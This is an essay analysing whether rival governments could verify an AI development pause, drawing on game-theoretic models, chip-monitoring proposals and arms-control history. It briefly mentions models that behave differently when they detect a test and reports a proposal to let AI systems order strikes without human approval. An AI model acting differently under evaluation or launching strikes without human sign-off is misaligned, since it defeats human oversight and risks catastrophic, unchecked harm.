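Gan assigns a value of 1 to a country's survival and 4 to strategic control over AI. The countries split control equally if both pause or both race, while a country whose secret advance succeeds gets all of it. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a disaster that wipes out both survival and control is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do.

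| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Its secret advance succeeds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Monitoring turns a secret advance into a gamble.

### The deterrence condition

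Evidence of cheating arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. The response window w is the time the complying country has to respond before the secret advance becomes decisive. If a finding arrives within the window, the complying country restarts its own development and both countries get the race payoff of 1.0. If none arrives, the cheating country gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. The threat to restart is believable because the complying country gets more from a race than from waiting.

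The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−m × w). If its rival complies, a country that cheats can therefore expect

3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w))

before monitoring costs. Cheating doesn't pay if this is no more than the 2.5 from compliance, which requires e^(−m × w) to be at most 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. In other words, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough. Taking logarithms, m × w must be at least 0.383.

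At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so the response window is 12 months. To deter cheating, monitoring must detect it at a rate of 0.383/12 = 0.032 times per month, or once every 31 months on average. Such weak monitoring is enough because a nation that cheats gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival catches it in time.

A government that misjudged the odds, or valued victory more than Gan assumes, might cheat anyway, and it would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings per month, six times as many.

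### The participation condition

Each country also has to prefer the agreement to a race. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each of them 27m, so a country will join only if

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0

which means that m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. The 0.032 needed at the start is well within that limit and leaves each country with a payoff of 1.64. But 0.19 findings per month would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. Even at 0.056, the chance of catching a cheat within 12 months is only 49 per cent. Countries that join voluntarily must therefore accept that a determined cheat would succeed about half the time.

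Together, the two conditions require a response window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

Meeting both conditions makes mutual restraint possible, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium. With 0.032 findings per month, a country that complies while its rival cheats can expect a payoff of 0.73 before monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 if it cheats too. A country would have to be certain of its rival's compliance before complying itself, because cheating on a compliant rival is worth exactly as much as complying. By the same equations, the trust it needs would fall to 64 per cent with 0.04 findings per month and 36 per cent with 0.056. Two governments that distrusted each other might therefore want more monitoring than Gan's minimum, although at 0.056 the cost would cancel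 out their gains from cooperating.

### Why a pause weakens with age

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from adopting what the leader has already discovered. As the gap narrows, it has less left to adopt and has to rely more on its own slower research.

During the pause, however, both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in Gan's example. Neither side's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but a country that starts cheating in the second year has far more chips than it had in the first and catches up sooner.

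| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for it. An agreement can therefore fail even if neither government has cheated or changed its goals. A fixed inspection standard would fail too. Detecting a secret advance after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a follower that began cheating at month 12 would overtake the leader in less than ten months.

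*Against racing to AGI* predicts that the threat of sabotage will similarly become less of a deterrent. Better algorithms and chips don't depend on a few large data centres, so developers might eventually surpass today's best models without building anything big enough for a rival to find and attack. Gan's model gives a date for this kind of decline, but it accounts only for growth in computing power. If researchers also kept finding better algorithms during the pause, the response window would shrink faster.

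### How to make an agreement last longer

Monitoring at half the cost would keep the agreement going until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up. At double the cost, the countries would never sign. If the complying country took one month to restart its development after cheating was found, the agreement would last only until month 14.8, and with a two-month delay only until month 10.9. A government would therefore want to keep its researchers and data centres ready, which its rival could easily mistake for preparation to cheat.

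Gan also suggests that the agreement should commit both countries to the same amount of safety research and have inspectors verify it. Without that commitment, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matching the leader's research lowers the chance of a disaster from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, or by about a third. In the payoff example, the same proportional cut lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and monitoring is worth more. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5, and matched research still helps as long as verifying it raises monitoring costs by less than 27 per cent.

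The real benefit may be smaller. Gan assumes that matched research makes only cooperation safer, but the follower's scientists would still know what they had learned if the agreement collapsed. That knowledge would make a race safer too, and therefore more tempting.

The simulation may understate how much the follower's safety matters. It assumes that the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves the chance of a disaster at 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent, because the follower eventually resumes development knowing less about safety.

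### Less time between equals

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months, because it would rely on its own research from the start. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At Gan's assumed cost, the two countries would never reach an agreement. At half that cost they could, because the minimum window would fall to 3.4 months.

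If the countries also had equally capable AI, a secret advance would immediately put the country that cheated ahead. The time the other side had to respond would depend on how large a lead had to be to be decisive. If a decisive lead took six months of full-speed progress, no agreement would be possible. If it took 12 months, an agreement could last until month 12.4, and if it took 18, until month 22.8. If Arbel and Tokson are right that a small lead in AI is worth little, an agreement between equals would be much easier.

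An uneven division of power shortens the agreement too. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of strategic control instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent it would last less than three months.

A leader can gain time by guarding its discoveries. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. The leader therefore has a reason to keep its methods secret even while negotiating over openness.

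### How far to trust the numbers

Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for choosing the values of survival and control, and the other payoffs are also illustrative. The agreement can be quite sensitive to all these values. In the simulation, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of disaster, so a country that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than join the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be believable, and no amount of monitoring could deter the rival. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, but the agreement lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

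Making AI less dangerous doesn't solve this problem. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat to race is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails within days. A pause backed by that threat therefore works only if the danger is big enough that both sides want the pause, but not so big that neither would dare to end it.

Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated for the whole 36 months would pass the stopped leader. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpassed the best human scientists, at month 39.6. If being first to that level is all that matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

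Monitoring in Gan's model never raises a false alarm. If false alarms occurred at a rate of only 0.01 per month, there would be an 11 per cent chance each year that one would restart a race between two countries that were both complying. *Against racing to AGI* describes a worse mistake, in which a government fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced AI there. Monitoring in the model also uses only resources and reveals no secrets, so the real drawbacks of an agreement could be much greater.

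### A simpler test

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips. The processor could prove what a chip had been used for, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. They then ask how large an advantage a country would have to gain for cheating to be rational.

In their model, cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and both losing and a disaster are worth 0. Cheating starts a race that has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If the country that cheats first would otherwise win with probability P, cheating doesn't pay as long as

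1.5 × 0.9 × P < 1

or P is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think that the chips could reveal violations quickly enough to keep P below this level. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, and a cheat would need only slightly better than even odds. A greater danger raises it again, to about 0.75 if the chance of disaster is 33 per cent.

They admit that governments would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, which makes cheating more attractive. If losing were worth 0.3, for example, the original limit of 0.74 would fall to 0.68. The test also leaves out the cost of monitoring and holds P fixed, although Gan's results suggest it would rise with computing power.

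By the same formula, a leading country with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race would refuse to sign, because it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement. It would sign if the chance of disaster were above 17 per cent, or if the trailing country offered concessions.

Aarne and Petrie think that chips that only report what they are doing might support a more stable agreement than chips that enforce the rules. If one country secretly found a way to unlock its own enforcement chips, the rules would still restrict its rival, which would need time to get around them. With reporting chips, the rival could respond at once. But if the agreement collapsed, both sides would have plenty of unrestricted hardware.

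They also explain how inspectors could catch sabotage at the factory by thoroughly testing one device in every thousand. If a country had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. About 380 tampered devices would be enough to reach Gan's 32 per cent, provided the test always exposed the tampering in time. But sampling can't find chips from a factory the inspectors don't know about.

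### Would a five-year pause pass?

*Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends a far more ambitious agreement. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and AI research is public. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that the supply of new chips would be easy to control because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them.

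Five years is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Planning a longer pause doesn't help either. When Gan doubles the planned pause from 36 to 72 months in a version with slower AI progress, cooperation still fails at month 19.1.

But computing power grows much more slowly in *Plan A* than in Gan's example, where it quadruples every year. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) quotes growth rates for *Plan A* of between about 26 and 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040. Gan's agreement fails after computing power grows roughly ninefold, which would take between about three and nine and a half years at those rates. A five-year pause might therefore last, judging by this measure alone.

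Other features of *Plan A* leave less time. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. *Plan A* pauses at a more advanced stage, when, in Gan's model, the same chips would produce research ten times as fast. Public research also removes most of the leader's head start, which brings the two countries close to the case of equal rivals. As Forethought points out, everyone would also know the forbidden algorithms, so a cheater could use them immediately.

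Forethought calls the unused computing power "dry tinder". It estimates that if the agreement broke down in 2033, a burst of AI-driven progress that would once have taken a year might take two weeks, and by 2040 it might take less than a day. With a two-week response window, deterrence in Gan's example would need about 14 times as many findings per month as the countries would pay for.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If one country cheated, the other could destroy its data centres. Harsher punishment makes cheating easier to deter. In Gan's example, if getting caught reduced a cheat's payoff to 0 instead of 1.0, a 22 per cent chance of timely detection would be enough to deter cheating, and the agreement would last beyond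 month 30.

Gan's condition for a believable threat still applies, and Forethought doubts that either government would carry this one out. If China caught the United States cheating, it could start a war that destroyed both countries' data centres, or it could race and keep its own. War would leave each country with a protected reserve of chips, and China's would be only a tenth the size of America's. If China raced instead, its total computing power in 2040 would be more than half of America's. The threat would also have to cover chip factories and robots, and so most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy the data centres before anyone had checked it.

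It might be safer to stop building data centres. In Gan's model the response window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a freeze on hardware would stop it shrinking. Forethought leans towards freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly, and a list of suggestions for further work on *Plan A* accepts that limiting computing power would be easier to enforce. In *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* (2026), one of the plan's co-authors defends building more because inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas, and because extra computing power lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods.

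That defence makes most sense if the main worry is a small hidden project. The post cites an estimate that China could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power to one. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a hidden project would gain little from the growth in declared data centres, and Gan's response window would shrink more slowly. But a government that openly took over its declared data centres would benefit from all that growth. Inspectors would notice quickly, but they might have only days to respond. The post puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement at around 20 per cent. It also cites a 50 per cent chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years, and better detection alone would not prevent that.

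Monitoring also becomes harder as the number of chips grows. If a million hidden chips were dangerous, inspectors would have to account for 99 per cent of 100 million chips, but 99.9 per cent of a billion. Gan's model keeps the cost of monitoring fixed, so an agreement could fail sooner than the model predicts.

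## Why might governments refuse inspection, and when have rivals accepted it?

In Gan's model, monitoring uses up resources but reveals no secrets, whereas real inspectors see more than they came to check. An official counting missiles at a base also learns how the base defends itself, which would be useful in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons. Inspection has to show enough to prove that a country is complying without showing so much that the country becomes vulnerable. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

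The more familiar explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation must be incomplete, because a government could remove the fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Inspections could also save a great deal of money by letting rivals agree to build fewer weapons while keeping the same balance of power. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

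### The two requirements

In one model of arms control, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by attacking or by arming too. An agreement must be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough that the inspecting state won't attack using what it learns. The results are similar when both states can arm.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 10. A conflict would destroy 0.5 of the 10, leaving the inspecting state with 5.5 and the other state with 4. In each period, the other state could spend 0.1 on a secret weapons project with a 10 per cent chance of success. Success would raise its expected payoff from a conflict to 7. Both states value a payoff in the next period at 90 per cent of the same payoff now.

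By Coe and Vaynman's equations, a large enough reward for compliance will prevent cheating if the inspecting state has at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting the project in each period. If spies and satellites alone give it that chance, the two states can have an agreement without inspectors. Otherwise, the second state has to admit inspectors.

But the second state could expel the inspectors and start arming, which would be worth about 4.2 to it. The agreement has to give it at least that much, so the inspecting state can get at most 5.8. If inspectors learn enough to make attacking worth 6 to the inspecting state instead of 5.5, that state gains more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The other state will foresee this and refuse inspection. Inspectors who notice 40 per cent of secret projects could therefore support an agreement if their discoveries raised the value of attacking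 to 5.7, but not if they raised it to 6.

If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some level of imperfect inspection would always make an agreement possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This assumes that inspection requires few resources, unlike in Gan's model, and that false alarms are rare.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce material for a bomb, so inspectors can watch them without visiting many other sites. Turning that material into a weapon takes less space and can look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors might have to search military bases across the country to rule it out. The trade-off is also milder for a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, because outsiders already know much of what inspectors would see.

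### Refusing with nothing to hide

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure shows how much was at stake, but it doesn't measure what share of failed agreements the trade-off explains.

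By 1996, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide a weapons project, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

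Senior American officials wrongly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think there would have been no war without the trade-off, but this is hard to establish, since Washington was already trying to remove Saddam by other means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that AI inspectors could presume a country is breaking the rules if it refuses to cooperate, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. The Iraq case shows that this presumption can be wrong, with serious consequences.

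Britain refused inspection in the early 1930s to hide its military weakness. The Admiralty reported that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. A government whose AI was worse than its allies and rivals believed might refuse inspection for the same reason.

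### Counting from outside

The great powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, neither of which provided for inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily find out about them. Military aircraft and soldiers were much harder to count, because a country could quickly turn civilian aircraft factories to military use and conscript civilians, and no agreement on air or land forces followed.

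Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, give a less favourable account of the naval treaties. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit. They also cite a historian's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Their most striking example, the battleship *Yamato*, is less relevant because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaties. Still, spies seem to have been able to count ships but not to determine their tonnage. Coe and Vaynman accept that small excesses went undetected, but reply that the British thought these hardly mattered.

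In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number of nuclear missiles, with inspectors on both sides. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By 1972 satellites had improved enough for the two countries to sign the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, without inspectors. Satellites could photograph missile silos but not the missiles inside, so the agreement limited launchers instead of missiles.

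Governments therefore tend to put limits on things they can see, even if something else matters more. SALT I left both sides free to improve their missiles. A limit on chips could similarly leave developers free to find better algorithms.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites couldn't keep track of intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting each side inspect any missile-related site at any time. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into Kellogg's cereal factory. Coe and Vaynman write in their appendix that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame. As an agreement came closer, American officials began to worry that Soviet inspectors would study American radar and stealth aircraft.

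The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty relied on more limited inspection. The Soviet Union built the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 in the same factory, and the two missiles had identical first stages. Opening every container would have shown which missile was inside, but also how the permitted one worked. American engineers instead designed an X-ray device that checked the dimensions of the second stage through the closed container. Inspectors at the factory gate learned little except whether a banned missile was leaving. The Soviets later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

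The device wasn't the only reason for the agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had concluded that the generals opposed inspection mainly to hide disorganisation. One general warned that inspectors would "see all that shame", and the politicians overruled him. Coe and Vaynman interpret this as a new judgment that the trade-off was mild. They may be right, but a leader who badly wants an agreement may also accept a risk that his predecessors would have refused. Coe and Vaynman can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because they measure the severity of the trade-off partly by what officials thought of it.

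Later treaties extended inspection to long-range weapons. Under New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The host could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that in 2021 a new American administration extended the treaty for five years without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension to put pressure on Russia.

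Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Vladimir Putin accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and called its wish to inspect Russian nuclear sites absurd. Whatever his real motives, he was appealing to the security requirement, because an inspection procedure that was safe enough in 2010 no longer looked safe when the two sides were close to war.

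### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

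The United States opposed inspections in 1991 despite the discovery of such a large programme. It did so mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite. Negotiators also disagreed about commercial secrets and export controls.

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, rivals make no agreement when they can neither detect cheating from outside nor safely admit inspectors. Biological weapons fit these conditions well, but the two superpowers still signed a treaty banning them, most likely because the United States had already renounced them in 1969 and gave up almost nothing by signing. The case suggests that rivals may sign a ban that neither can verify, but that such a ban won't stop a government that wants the weapons.

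### What would an AI inspector learn?

Large data centres, like battleships, are easy to find, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. But the same chips can serve a hospital, a chatbot or an army, just as the same biology lab can work on medicines or weapons. Counting a country's chips shows roughly how much computing power it has, which its rival may already be able to estimate. To learn how the country uses those chips, an inspector has to look much more closely.

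*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any large training run in advance. Checking the declarations might require information about how the chips connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. An inspector could use this to work out how fast the inspected country could assemble computing power in a crisis, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory organises training.

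Model weights are even more sensitive, because anyone with a copy can run the model. In the earlier example, an inspection that leaked them could push the value of breaking the agreement far above 5.8 and let a lagging country catch up in a day. No leading country would accept inspection on those terms, even if it intended to comply.

AI also makes the trade-off worse by helping rivals infer more from the data they receive. If a rival's AI compared a harmless-looking series of reports on chip use with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, the comparison might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better systems. Daley therefore expects a vicious circle in which a country that fears such analysis provides less data, and its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access.

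Technical improvements can't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The ban needed inspectors because instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

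### Confirming a claim without showing the data

The methods that might ease the trade-off start with each government declaring how many advanced chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, because a developer can spread a training run over many small sites.

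Next, inspectors would have to confirm what the chips were doing. One option, which would not require them to see any code, is to slow down the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to train a large model together with other groups.

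Another option is to rerun part of a declared training run and check whether the results match. Power meters and similar sensors could show how much computing the data centre had done in total. If the declared work accounted for nearly all of it, too little would be left for a secret run. But the rerun would require the code and data, so it would have to take place in a computing centre that both countries trusted.

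That centre could belong to a neutral party that reported only whether each country was complying. Coe and Vaynman say that such a monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off altogether. But each government would have to believe that the monitor would report cheating and that the other side had not infiltrated it. The CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq even though the inspectors worked for an international body. Some AI chips already offer a partial substitute called confidential computing, which could run only programs that both sides had approved and hide the data from both. It may not yet be secure against a determined government.

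The table shows how ready the main methods are, according to the two reports.

| Method | What it could confirm | What it might give away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips stay in place | Layout and security of the site | Possible now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any rule | Whatever the staff know | Possible now |
| Slower connections between groups of chips | The groups aren't training one large model | Very little | Small changes to existing technology |
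| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| A secure processor beside each chip | The chip did the work its owner declared | Little, unless someone breaks its security | Under two years for one version |
| Repeating part of a training run | The declared run is genuine | Code and data, if the centre leaks | Needs a computing centre both sides trust |

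The two-year estimate dates from November 2024 and covers designing and testing the device, which engineers could then add to existing chips. The same report predicts that most other methods will need years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise says that countries could probably get around both built-in chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblowers will be effective, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

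Both reports are hopeful that governments could verify an agreement, and the earlier one argues that physical access can often replace missing technology. But a worried government will refuse physical access. For now, countries could probably count each other's declared chips without revealing much, but checking in detail what those chips are doing would still require a great deal of trust in each other's inspectors.

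Joint research could change this before any treaty exists. Daley cites a group of scientists who developed and tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions. Those methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the process took two decades, and Daley doesn't think there is that much time for AI.

### Agreements that reward their members

Governments might also accept more inspection if joining an agreement gave them something they wanted. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade in these chemicals between members and non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Members later set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

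Trade restrictions can make such a treaty self-enforcing, meaning that each country complies because it does better inside than outside. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 3 units, and being outside the treaty costs it 1 unit in lost trade for every ten members. If the treaty has 20 members, the country stays out, because staying out costs it only 2 units. If the treaty has 40 members, staying out would cost it 4 units, so it joins, which makes joining more attractive to the next country.

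AI has no exact equivalent. A country that expected to gain a decisive lead might not care about lost trade, and if the United States and China both stayed outside an agreement, other countries could hardly isolate them. Access to chips might still be a useful incentive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if exporters could check how a buyer used its chips, they might not have to ban sales to whole countries. A government might then open its data centres to inspection to get better chips.

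Rules about visible equipment can also be easier to enforce than rules about behaviour. Downs and colleagues describe how governments tried from 1954 to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea. Ships often exceeded the limit many times over, and few were caught. In 1978, new rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain a ship that lacked them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. Requiring secure processors on AI chips would apply the same idea, but a great power that broke the rule could not be detained as a ship can.

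### Does compliance show that a treaty works?

States keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without any threat of punishment. Some scholars concluded that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of resources, and that help and discussion work better than sanctions. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but think it proves much less than these scholars claim, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before if it also switches to easier music.

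"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) proposes measuring a treaty by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A deeper agreement makes cheating more rewarding, so it needs a stronger threat to support it. In the paper's example of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of a two-period trade war can support a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of an endless trade war can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

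By this measure, many arms treaties were shallow. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues think even the Montreal Protocol achieved little at first. They quote the economist Scott Barrett's view that it may not have achieved much more than countries would have alone, and note that most of the cuts came before ratification. But Barrett was writing in 1994, when poorer countries hadn't yet had to make cuts, so this is weak evidence about the trade restrictions and payments that later persuaded them to join.

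The INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent, were much deeper. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as evidence that deep agreements can survive without enforcement, because the Soviet Union was changing so fast that nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties. The American-Chinese promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is shallow in this sense, so even if both countries keep it, that would be weak evidence about whether they would keep a limit on AI models.

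Some evidence suggests that a record of compliance matters in itself. Kaplow (2022), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, studied nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the non-proliferation agreements were more likely to seek nuclear weapons when there had been more violations in recent years. Kaplow argues that each member complies only as long as others do, and uses their record to judge whether they will. If states had only agreed to do what they would have done anyway, one country's cheating should not have made others more likely to cheat.

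This partly answers Downs and colleagues. But a dangerous period could have driven several countries to seek weapons at once, even if none of them was reacting to the treaty's record. And even if Kaplow is right, a record of keeping easy promises may not reassure a government about a hard one. I still expect a few years of honest chip declarations to help, because they would give each side practice in checking the other and some evidence of how the other treats inspectors. By the same reasoning, one proven violation could do lasting damage.

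What a government does when it catches another cheating also matters. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. A five-year delay would be too long in Gan's main example, where a country has at most 12 months to respond to a secret advance.

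## Which AI agreements do these conditions favour?

A slow response to cheating matters less when an agreement requires little of governments. If China stopped answering a crisis line, the United States would lose a useful contact, whereas it might lose the AI race if China secretly built a much more capable model during a pause. The table ranks seven kinds of agreement from least to most demanding.

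| Agreement | Data shared | Temptation to cheat | Means of detection | What is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis contacts | Names, numbers and the facts of an emergency | Very low | Test calls | Whoever answers has no authority |
| Incident notices | What went wrong, and sometimes how | Low for public models, high for secret ones | Leaks, or damage abroad | A warning shows that its sender is ahead |
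| Joint safety research | Ways to control and supervise models | Moderate: learning without contributing | Comparing contributions | The methods also speed up the rival |
| Common testing standards | Test methods and some scores | Moderate: submitting a weaker model | Independent retests | The tests miss the danger |
| Declared computing power | Number, place and owner of chips | Moderate: leaving some out | Factory records, satellites, site visits | A factory nobody knows about |
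| Capability limits | Scores of the best models, including unreleased ones | High | Outside evaluators, whistleblowers | The yardstick doesn't track capability |
| Verified pause | What all large groups of chips are doing | Very high | Inspectors, sensors, repeated training runs | The response window becomes too short |

The ranking is approximate, since reporting a danger in a secret model could harm a government more than declaring a few data centres. But the last two kinds, capability limits and pauses, differ sharply from the rest because they require a government to slow its AI development. It therefore needs monitoring that meets both the deterrence condition and the participation condition. A government that answers a crisis line or declares its chips can still develop AI as fast as it likes, so if its rival cheats, it has given away some information but lost little time.

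Several American experts came to a similar view at the Brookings Institution in October 2026. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought the two countries could exchange safety methods, such as ways to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, without accepting binding limits. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that arms control was a suitable framework yet, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such talks would need.

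### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Eight weeks later, the two met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same gathering he opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

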